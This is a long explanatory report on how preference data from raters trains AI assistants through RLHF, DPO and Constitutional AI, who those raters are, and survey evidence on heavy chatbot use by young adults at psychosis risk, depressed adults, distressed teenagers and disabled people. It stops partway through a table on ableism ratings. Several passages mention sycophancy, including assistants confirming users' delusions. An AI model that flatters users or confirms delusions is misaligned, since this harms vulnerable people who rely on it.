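# Whose preferences train AI assistants when vulnerable groups use them most heavily

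## How do people's preferences train an assistant, and who are those people?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. A model with only that training writes fluently, but it reproduces whatever the text contained, including abuse and bad advice. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it answers. Much of this fine-tuning depends on preference data, which are records of which answer a person preferred out of two or more, or of the scores they gave. Most of these people are general raters, recruited by companies without regard to whether they belong to a particular vulnerable group. Their choices shape what the assistant tells everyone, including teenagers in distress, people at risk of psychosis and disabled people.

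In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) used a language model to write two versions of a conversation in which a middle-school student tells a chatbot that the day was awful because a project group ignored all the student's ideas. In the warm version the chatbot replies, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the plain version it mentions that AI has no feelings, adds that many students feel left out in such situations, and describes what tends to help. Both versions encourage the student to speak up. A rater comparing them might be a contractor in her thirties, working through a long queue of comparisons, who never used a chatbot as a lonely thirteen-year-old. She has to pick one version, whether she finds the warm answer comforting or thinks it makes promises a machine cannot keep.

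Kim and colleagues showed both conversations to 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. Excluding participants who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the warm version, while 13.8% of the children and 28.8% of the parents preferred the plain one. The rest liked both equally. These results show that an adult and the kind of person who would receive the answers can judge the same two answers differently. They don't measure the gap between raters and distressed teenagers, because the story concerns an everyday hurt rather than a crisis and parents are not paid raters. Parents presumably also know their own child far better than a contractor would.

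### From a comparison to a changed assistant

The best-known way of turning such choices into behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026) simplifies it to four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. People rank several answers to the same question. If more than one person ranked them, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and finally uses its scores to fine-tune the assistant.

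OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented cases. Ouyang and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers first wrote good answers themselves, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeler ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so labelers could provide many comparisons with little work. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text.

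The link between that number and a human choice is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance. If A scores one point more than B, a rater should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labelers' own written answers scored zero on average.

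In the experiment with the student's two chatbots, 83% of the children and 65% of the parents chose the warm answer, excluding ties. Developers commonly discard ties, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the makers of six model families disclose about their training. Under the formula, a reward model fitted exactly to the children's choices would score the warm answer 1.58 points above the plain one, and one fitted to the parents' choices would score it 0.62 points above. The disagreement between the groups changes only how strongly the reward model favors the warm answer, which ranks first either way.

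That strength matters in the last step, when the reward model scores the assistant's answers to prompts and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the assistant from producing odd text that happens to score well, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before this stage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the plain one by exp(gap/β). With β at 1, the children's rewards would multiply those odds by about 4.8 and the parents' rewards by about 1.9. Smaller values of β push both assistants toward giving the majority's answer nearly every time, which is one reason pooling everybody's votes can disadvantage a minority.

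No person judges the assistant's answers during this stage. In the InstructGPT project, the assistant practiced on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. If a teenager's question was among them, the reward model would have graded the answer by predicting what a contractor would have said. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the labelers' own earlier judgments could also misread what users wanted, because the labelers had not written most of the prompts they judged.

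Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, simplifies the computation by removing the separate reward model, but it doesn't change whose preferences are used. It treats the quantity in the penalty above, β times the log of how much more probable an answer has become, as the answer's reward. It then puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, which raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Chalkidis found the method in the documents for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.

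A larger change came with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a language model compares two answers against a written principle and picks the one that fits better, and these choices serve as preference data. A model can also write answers that follow the principles, which training then contrasts with answers that do not. Anthropic said it developed the method to make explicit the values that human feedback leaves implicit. People still influence the process at other points. They write the principles, which today are often part of a developer's behavior policy (its written rules and defaults for how the assistant should act), and earlier raters may have shaped the model that now judges the answers.

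### Who supplies the judgments

Contractors did most of the early work. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It chose people who did well on a screening test, which partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and rankings. According to a survey of the labelers reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), 52.6% were Southeast Asian and 31.6% were white. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The number of contractors can also overstate how widely the work was shared. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, ten contractors from Upwork supplied around a quarter of the data and 46 from Surge AI supplied the rest. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the five busiest contractors produced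 about half of all the data.

Anthropic used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. For HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, it mainly recruited experienced American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific. It chose not to drop workers for disagreeing with its researchers, hoping to get more varied data, and this left more disagreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers and raters made the same choice only 63% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Even with Anthropic's looser selection, 68% of the workers were white and more than 70% had a degree.

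*PKU-SafeRLHF*, by the Chinese researchers Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), gives an unusually full account of such a workforce. Twenty-eight full-time crowd workers judged 166,800 pairs of answers, roughly 6,000 each. They earned an estimated 8.02 to 9.07 US dollars an hour, while the minimum wage in Beijing was 3.69 dollars. They had experience labeling text for commercial language models and followed a long handbook that defined 19 categories of harm, including psychological harm. An earlier project by a related group, *Safe RLHF* (2023), assessed roughly 200 candidates and kept 70 as annotators.

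In-house staff seldom produce most of the comparisons, but they set the standard other labelers must meet. WebGPT's researchers completed around 100 tasks themselves and tracked how often contractors agreed with them. At Peking University, batches of PKU-SafeRLHF labels passed through GPT-4, then a human quality team, and then the researchers, who required more than 85% consistency with their own standards. Batches that failed the GPT-4 check went back to the workers for relabeling. Checks like these catch carelessness, but they would also flag a worker who judges an answer about self-harm differently from the research team because they have lived through depression, and the results would not distinguish the two.

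Some preference data comes from people who were not hired to provide it. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where volunteers mark the posts they like, and Meta included Stack Exchange data for Llama 2. Users of finished products also contribute when they click thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two answers. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback this way. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), preference data often comes from a mixture of paid work and consumer use. User clicks are the source most likely to include a number of distressed teenagers or people with psychosis. But developers can't tell from a click who made it or what state they were in, and people who click may differ from those who don't.

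Other language models now do a growing share of the judging. Besides their role in the training against written principles described above, they assist human raters. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, GPT-4 suggested labels and gave reasons, which the crowd workers could see when they made their decisions. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers on 82.3% of cases, slightly below the 85.1% agreement between the crowd workers and the human quality team. However, the workers' decisions were not independent of GPT-4's suggestions, because they had just read them.

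It is hard to say how much of this applies to commercial assistants today, because their makers now disclose less about their raters. In the documents that Chalkidis read, up to September 2025, nearly all the detailed accounts of raters date from 2022 and 2023. For Claude 4, Anthropic said that it works with data-work platforms whose workers, among other tasks, select preferred outputs, but it did not give the workers' number or demographics. In its GPT-5 document, OpenAI mentions training against sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users when an assistant should correct them, but does not say who rated the answers. Meta's Llama 4 card refers to human-generated data from vendors. Google's Gemma reports and Alibaba's Qwen reports do not cover hiring. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

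Research from 2026 describes the industry only in general terms. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that paid annotators in managed crowdwork or contractor systems produce the preference labels, and proposes a way to audit whether working conditions distort their choices. Nobody has yet established whether they do. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that data workers' judgments stand in for "human preferences", while most end users, including people seeking mental health support, have little influence on design.

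### What the records leave out

Developers who describe their raters use the categories of an ordinary opinion poll. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which covers DeepMind's assistant Sparrow, gives one of the most thorough descriptions. All of its raters lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Its tables break them down by age, gender, ethnicity, household income, sexual orientation and education, but not by disability or mental health. For the multilingual model Aya, Cohere paid its evaluation raters 30 Canadian dollars an hour. It did not formally ask about their backgrounds and knew only what they chose to mention, according to *Aya Model* (2024).

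One exception is *KoSBi* (2023), a Korean dataset about social bias whose 200 crowd workers were asked about disability. One said yes, 194 said no and five preferred not to answer. The dataset contains no preference comparisons, so it shows only that a project can ask. The single yes is best read as a minimum, because people who depend on a platform for their next contract have reasons to keep quiet about a disability, and more reasons to keep quiet about psychosis. An earlier OpenAI project tried to make answering safer with a voluntary, anonymous survey that could not affect hiring, and 21 labelers took part. The project's paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also argued that members of groups affected by a model should be among its labelers.

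In a pool of several dozen adults, some have probably been depressed and a few may live with a disability, though the records don't show it. Without those records, no one can separate their choices from the rest and see whether they differ. Their choices may also not reflect their own views. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) draw on studies of annotation work to argue that annotators under strict quality rules tend to put what they believe the client wants ahead of their own view. If that is right, a developer could hire a perfectly diverse workforce and still get back its own opinions.

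Whether this is a fault depends on what raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three answers. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The ideal rater then imitates the designers' judgment well, and personal experience of distress is irrelevant. Raters may instead supply evidence, for example about whether an answer would hurt someone. A developer should then look first for people with relevant knowledge, which can include first-hand knowledge. Or raters may have some authority to decide, in which case they need to be a random or representative sample of the public. The case for asking vulnerable groups is most direct if raters supply evidence. A representative sample would include only a few members of a small group.

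A general rater's choice may also not reflect a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of behavioral research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The verdict on harm can therefore depend heavily on which raters stay in the pool, though the result does not show that experience of a problem makes a rater more consistent. A contractor choosing between two replies to a lonely child could plausibly be making up an opinion in the same way.

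Researchers outside the usual pipeline have recruited more widely. The PRISM dataset contains preferences from 1,500 English speakers. Other efforts include the Community Alignment dataset and a project that is surveying around 15,000 people in five countries. Peter and Devlin credit such efforts with bringing in under-represented groups, but object that participants have no say over the finished model after giving their input. A much smaller study, of 44 people, gave participants more room for discussion.

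### Vulnerable groups and heavy use

A vulnerable group is a group of people who share a condition or circumstance that raises their risk of harm from a bad answer or leaves them fewer alternatives. People with psychosis can meet the first criterion, since an assistant that confirms a delusion may harm them in a way it would not harm most users. A blind person with no other quick way to learn what a letter says meets the second. Membership can be temporary and doesn't require a diagnosis, so a teenager can belong for a few difficult months. Not every teenager is a member. In Kim and colleagues' sample, parents reported a mental health diagnosis for a third of the children.

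Heavy use means frequent or long use by one person. It differs from reach, the share of a group that has ever tried an assistant, and surveys often report only reach. In the same sample, 90% of the children had used ChatGPT, but 20% used it daily or almost daily, and 16% had used it only a few times. High reach is therefore weak evidence of dependence.

The size of a rater pool matters because a small pool may include very few people from a group that uses the assistant heavily. Suppose a vulnerable group makes up 5% of an assistant's users and each member sends four times as many messages as other people do. The group would send about 17% of all messages, but a pool of 40 raters that mirrored the users would include only two of its members.

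## Are vulnerable groups the heaviest users?

Whether any real vulnerable group resembles the one in that example depends partly on what "heaviest users" means. Besides greater reach, the phrase can mean greater intensity, where members who use assistants do so more often or for longer, or greater volume, where the group accounts for a large share of all use.

A group can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a group that makes up 1% of users adds little volume even if its members use an assistant twice as much as everyone else. Volume is the most directly relevant to choosing raters, because it determines how many of an assistant's answers go to the group. It is also the hardest to measure, since even surveys that ask about frequency allow only a rough estimate.

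### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They recruited participants on Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys and small tasks. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire on possible early symptoms of psychosis, marking which ones they had experienced and how much distress each caused. The researchers excluded 51 people who left too much of the questionnaire blank or failed attention checks. Of the remaining 952, 267 (28%) had a distress score of 20 or more, which placed them in the "elevated risk" group.

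By the paper's counts, almost the same share of each group had used generative AI: 241 of the 267 people at elevated risk (90%) and 605 of the 685 at low risk (88%). But among those users, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group. Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of users who used AI several times a day divided by the number who didn't, which is 53/188 in the elevated-risk group and 60/544 in the low-risk group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.56.

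The elevated-risk group also used chatbots more by two other measures. On days when they used a chatbot, 18.0% of this group started six or more conversations, compared with 9.5% of the low-risk group. On the day of the survey, 42.7% of the elevated-risk group had used one, compared with 30.5% of the low-risk group. The paper's abstract also lists sessions of more than 30 minutes among the differences, but the detailed results show 13.3% and 10.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People at elevated risk seem to use chatbots more often, rather than for longer at a time.

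Their reasons for coming back also differed. Among elevated-risk users, 46.5% regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of the low-risk group. A quarter of elevated-risk users agreed that "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions", compared with 6.1% of the low-risk group. Buck and Maheux could not tell whether such conversations helped or harmed users. But sycophancy is an obvious danger in these conversations, and people at elevated risk appear to have more of them.

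The same counts give a first estimate of volume. Of the 113 people who used AI several times a day, 53 (47%) were at elevated risk. People at elevated risk made up only 28% of all users (241 of 846), so they were over-represented among the most frequent users, although a majority of those 113 were still at low risk. The 47% is a share of people, not of messages, so someone who asks three short questions a day counts the same as someone who types for six hours.

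If frequent users send equally many messages in both groups, and less frequent users do too, the elevated-risk group's share of messages is roughly between 28% and 47%. The low end assumes that frequent users sent no more than anyone else, and the high end assumes that they sent practically all the messages. If each frequent user sent ten times as many as each other user, the share would be about 39%. Company logs have exact message counts but not the senders' scores on a psychosis questionnaire. Buck and Maheux recommend that future studies combine questionnaires with data collected from people's devices.

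These numbers need careful interpretation, mainly because the group is so broad. A high score on the questionnaire means that a formal evaluation is more likely to find a real risk of psychosis, but only a clinician can establish that risk. A cutoff that 28% of young adults meet must include many who will never develop the illness. The group's breadth also inflates its share of use. If a much narrower group, 1% of users, showed the same pattern, with 22.0% of its members using AI several times a day against 9.9% of everyone else, it would make up only about 2% of the most frequent users. The argument for special attention to people living with psychosis therefore has to rest on how intensively each person uses an assistant and how much damage a bad answer can do, rather than on the group's total use.

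The sample also has weaknesses. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that people who earn money on an online platform may be more likely than other young adults to use online tools of all kinds. Some respondents may also have clicked through the survey choosing high answers to everything, which would create a link between symptoms and AI use where none exists. Attention checks removed 44 people but may have missed others. Prolific resembles the crowdwork sites where developers have found raters, so if more than a quarter of its young adults screen positive, some rater pools may already contain a fair number of people with such symptoms.

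### Depression and suicidal thoughts

A much larger survey found a similar but far weaker pattern for depression. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analyzed survey responses from 20,847 American adults, collected in April and May 2025. Just over half had never used AI, and 10.3% used it at least daily. On a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks, 32.0% of daily users scored 10 or more out of 27, which indicates at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of scoring in that range.

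The average difference was about one point on the 27-point scale. People who used AI several times a day did not score higher than people who used it once a day, although they would be expected to if depression were closely related to how heavily people use AI. People with at least moderate depression were only slightly over-represented among daily users, making up 32.0% of them (688 of 2,152) compared with 26.5% of the whole sample.

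Daily use varied much more with other characteristics. In the study, 19% of people with a graduate degree used AI every day, compared with 7% of those who had not finished high school. The figures were 18% for households with an income of at least $100,000 and 7% for those below $25,000, and 13% for men and 8% for women. Nearly half of the daily users used AI for work. Well-paid graduates generally have better access to doctors, lawyers and tutors than poor people do, so if vulnerability means having fewer alternatives, daily use in this survey was concentrated among less vulnerable people. The results by race complicate this conclusion, since 13% of Black respondents were daily users, compared with 9% of white respondents.

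Surveys of use specifically for mental health show a stronger connection with distress. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults under 50. About 35% said they used AI to discuss or deal with mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week. The researchers classed 99 people (5.5%) as heavy users, meaning they used AI for this purpose every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days.

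People who had suicidal thoughts in the past year were about as likely as others to use AI for mental health at all (an odds ratio of 1.03 after adjustment for other characteristics), but they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. A survey that measured only whether people used AI for mental health would have missed this group's heavy use. By contrast, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression and anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of any use. Their association with heavy use was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

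Some results in the same study don't fit the idea that heavy users are lonely people with no other support. Having no close friend to confide in made no clear difference to either kind of use. People outside the paid workforce, including students, homemakers and the unemployed, had less than half the odds of heavy use. But the study had only 99 heavy users, so a few more or fewer could change these results noticeably. The 35% also can't be generalized to the whole country, because the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point.

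Estimates of chatbot use among people with a diagnosed or self-identified mental health condition are high but hard to compare. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* reports that 66.2% of 511 psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong had used general chatbots for emotional concerns. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites 48.7% among 499 American adults with self-identified conditions. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives 38% for a Dutch sample of 771 people with a current or past condition. It also gives a range of 24% to 47% for adults in general, which overlaps with the estimates for people with conditions. Differences in country, wording and recruitment could explain most of the gaps.

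Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported in November on research in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, compared with almost half of users with severe psychological distress. These figures still measure how many users sought this kind of help, not how heavily they used AI.

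There is less evidence about dependence, meaning having little support other than AI. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* describes people who had used an AI product made for emotional support until it left the market. Of those who also relied on general-purpose AI for support, about a quarter used it daily for this, and 48 of 152 called it their main source of support. These shares would presumably be much lower among ordinary users, or ordinary people in distress, because the people in this study had already chosen an AI well-being tool.

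### Teenagers in distress

Estimates of how many young people ask AI for support differ by a factor of nine. In the United States, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 13.1%. The team, led from the research organization RAND, repeated the exercise about nine months later and reported 19.2% in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). In England and Wales, the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity concerned with youth violence, found 25% using the questionnaire printed in its *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025). *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found only 2.7% among pupils in English schools.

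| Survey | When | Ages | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, first US survey | February to March 2025 | 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second US survey | November 2025 | 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund, England and Wales | May to July 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used AI chatbots as a source of advice or support | 25% |
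| Okechukwu and colleagues, England | February to May 2025 | Mainly 11–18 | Used AI for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

The two English figures come from the same half of the same year, so growth in AI use cannot explain much of the gap between them. The wording probably explains a good deal of it. The Youth Endowment Fund showed teenagers a list of "online or digital sources of advice or support", which included AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, and asked them to tick all they had used. The question followed several others about mental health, but it did not mention mental health or specify a time period. When the charity announced the results in *AI and Teenagers*, however, it described them as use for mental health support and said that teenagers had used online support in general within the past year.

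Okechukwu and colleagues instead asked pupils where they had gone for mental health support in the past year, listing AI platforms among options ranging from informational websites to specialist services. A girl who had asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could reasonably report it in the charity's survey but not in this one. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that this framing may have produced a more conservative estimate.

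Age explains less of the difference between the surveys than one might expect. More than half of the pupils in the school survey were in the stage for ages 11 to 14, and the American surveys found that younger adolescents use AI less for this purpose. But even if all 662 users had been in the older stages, they would have made up only about 6% of the pupils in those stages. The samples also differed in setting and recruitment. Okechukwu and colleagues' pupils answered during the school day, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. The charity recruited 10,835 teenagers from commercial online panels, often through their parents, and discarded 4,109 other responses, mostly because the respondent had repeatedly given the same extreme answer. Panel members all use the internet, and careless answers that escape such checks inflate the figure for anything uncommon.

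Both percentages can therefore be roughly right. About a quarter of teenagers had at some point taken advice of some kind from a chatbot, and far fewer thought of AI as somewhere they had gone for mental health support that year. Both shares have probably grown since.

The two English surveys agree much more closely on who these teenagers are. In the charity's survey, 38% of victims of serious violence and 44% of perpetrators had used a chatbot for advice or support, compared with 23% of those with no such experience. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025), 67% of teenagers with the greatest mental health difficulties had used some form of online support, compared with 53% of all teenagers. Okechukwu and colleagues found higher use among pupils who had self-harmed, were often lonely, often went without enough food, or had more symptoms of depression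 and anxiety. Trans and gender-diverse pupils had about twice the odds of use, and pupils from Asian backgrounds had more than three times the odds of white pupils.

People in these groups are more likely to use AI, but they may also have other support. In the school survey, 92.1% of the pupils who used AI for support had also received another kind of support, and only 52 had used AI alone. Many still wanted more help than they were getting.

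None of this shows how heavily vulnerable groups use chatbots, and the American surveys suggest that frequent use for mental health advice is uncommon. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice by November 2025, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of all those surveyed. A Pew Research survey that McBain and colleagues cite found that 28% of American teenagers used chatbots daily for any purpose. Most of teenagers' daily use must therefore be for something other than mental health advice, though distressed teenagers may send many of those other messages too.

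Between the two American surveys, the share of young people who had ever asked for such advice rose by almost half, but among those who had, the share who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Together, these figures imply that about 8.6% of all young people were asking at least monthly in early 2025 and about 8.2% in November. The comparison is tentative because the team changed the wording slightly and drew the sample differently, but it would be consistent with the habit spreading to many occasional users while the regular group stayed about the same size.

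In the second survey, respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot too (27.7%, against 19.2% of the whole sample). Among chatbot users, those who had talked to a physician did not ask significantly more often than the others. The comparison included only 184 users, so it could have missed a real difference.

A survey by the research company Surgo Health comes closest to identifying a distressed group of very frequent young users. Surgo questioned 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 in late 2025 and sorted them into types. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that "emotionally entangled superusers" made up 9% of young people who use AI. Those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group. But the label describes both emotional vulnerability and heavy use, so it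 is not surprising that people in the group show both.

Surgo's types also include "low-use anxious skeptics", who are distressed but distrust AI and keep away from it. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* puts them at 10%, about as numerous as the superusers. Distress evidently leads some young people to use chatbots and others to avoid them. The foundation, which took part in the research, adds that mental health varied widely among young people with similar levels of use, and calls frequency alone a poor indicator of risk or benefit. A developer that looked for vulnerable teenagers only among its most active accounts would miss many of them.

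### Older, autistic and blind people

Older people are the clearest case of a group that may need protection but does not use assistants heavily. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 3.7% of people aged 65 or over (155 of 4,185) used AI daily, compared with 14.2% of those aged 25 to 44. The older group made up a fifth of the sample but only 7% of its daily users. The true share of older people who use AI daily is probably even lower, because the online survey left out those who don't use the internet. Weighting training data by use would give older people less influence than weighting it by population.

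The surveys offer only hints about autistic people's use. Okechukwu and colleagues tested whether pupils who identified as neurodivergent, a broader category, were more likely to use AI for mental health support. They do not list neurodivergence among the characteristics for which they report a significant difference. The Youth Endowment Fund asked teenagers whether they had autism or thought they might, and separately whether they had used a chatbot for advice or support. Its data could therefore be used to check whether these teenagers were more likely than others to have used one, but not whether they used one more heavily, because the charity did not ask how often.

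Blind people are even harder to find in this research. Perlis and colleagues compared daily users by gender, age, education, income, race and urban or rural home, but not by disability. A large general survey would include few blind people, and fewer if its web pages worked badly with screen-reading software. It is plausible that blind or autistic people use assistants more than others do, but none of these surveys establishes it. A blind man who uses an assistant once a day to read the dose on a medicine bottle would count as a light user in most of them, though he may have more at stake in that one answer than a programmer has in a hundred.

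### Does distress lead to use, or use to distress?

All of these surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show what causes what. Someone who is depressed and sleeping badly may open a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. Long evenings with a chatbot may also leave less time for friends and make a person more depressed, or losing a job may cause both the low mood and the free time. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use worsening depression and with depression increasing AI use, and Buck and Maheux leave the same possibilities open for psychosis.

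Perlis and colleagues found that social media use did not account for the link between AI use and depression, so the link probably does not just reflect spending a lot of time online. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, while use for work or school was not. That could mean discussing private matters with AI does harm, or simply that people with troubles have more private matters to discuss.

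The people receiving an assistant's answers are vulnerable whether distress leads to heavy use or heavy use leads to distress, so the direction of cause matters less for deciding whose judgment should shape those answers than it does for medicine. But it matters a great deal for what a developer should do. If distress comes first, the obvious remedy is better answers. If heavy use itself deepens distress, an assistant that perfectly suits its most frequent users could be adding to their number, and getting them to use it less might help more than any change to its answers.

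People's reports of changes in their own behavior do not settle the matter. Ueda and colleagues asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for the same purpose. Of the 511 who answered, 28.4% said they went less often, including about half of the heavy users. But the drop was most common among people whose counseling had already ended, many of whom would have been going less often anyway.

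## Do these groups want different things from an assistant than general raters do?

Leaving vulnerable groups out of the rater pool would do little harm if they wanted the same answers as everyone else. Good evidence shows that people disagree about what an assistant should say, but there is much less evidence about whether disabled people, distressed teenagers or people at risk of psychosis differ from others as groups. The usual way of collecting preference data can also hide such differences.

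### How similar answers hide different preferences

The Community Alignment project, led by researchers at Meta, compared what people want from an assistant with what assistants provide. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. The researchers prepared three answers to each of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Two answers leaned toward opposite sides of a known divide in human values, and the third was balanced. Each participant saw 20 requests and, for each one, picked a favorite from these three answers and a standard one by Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

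The main analysis compared people's choices along two divides, one between traditional or religious values and secular ones, and the other between an emphasis on economic and physical security and an emphasis on personal freedom. Choices varied widely along both, more within countries than between them. Twenty-one language models then answered the same requests in their own words. Their English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and personal freedom, and only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more focused on security than those of any model. These people may still find the models' answers acceptable, but they would often choose something else if they could.

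Raters typically choose between answers that a model has produced independently, and these tend to resemble each other. On average, 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a security-minded one.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this matters, since a reward model learns only from differences between answers. Suppose a rater's reward for an answer is its quality plus w times its warmth, where w is negative for someone who dislikes warm chatbots. The difference between two answers is then

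R(A) − R(B) = [quality(A) − quality(B)] + w × [warmth(A) − warmth(B)]

If both answers to a lonely teenager are equally warm, the last term is zero and we can't learn anything about w from the choice, even if we recruit a thousand lonely teenagers as raters. Kim and colleagues could detect the children's preference for warmth because they wrote their two conversations to differ in warmth.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to have one model write four answers at once and tell it to make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a security-minded one to 53%. They then tried to train models toward each side of the two divides. Models trained on independently produced answers beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70 to 90% of the time.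 GPT-4o stood in for the raters, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not what any real group prefers. The answers would also have to vary in whatever the group cares about. An instruction to represent diverse values might yield a religious and a secular reply to a bereaved person, but not necessarily a short, literal one.

The researchers used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters who did not come from the YouGov survey.

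Neither sample was designed to find most vulnerable groups. YouGov matched its participants to each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race, so an analyst could compare older people, or people with little schooling, with everyone else. It did not match them by disability, psychosis or distress. A group that makes up 1% of the population would probably have about 150 members among 15,000 participants, but an analyst could compare them with the rest only if the questionnaire included questions that identified them. Distress is even harder to sample because people are unlikely to fill in a survey during a crisis.

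### What disabled people find ableist

Some researchers have recruited disabled people, mostly to judge ableist language, which treats disabled people as inferior, pitiable or in need of fixing. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments for ableism from 0 to 10. They also had four American and four Indian language models rate the same comments. Of the 100 comments in the English set, 85 had been classed as ableist in an earlier project with disabled people.

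On those 85, the two groups gave similar average scores, 6.47 in the United States and 6.97 in India, but their ratings of individual comments could differ widely.

| Comment | Disabled raters in the US | Disabled raters in India |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.11 | 9.56 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

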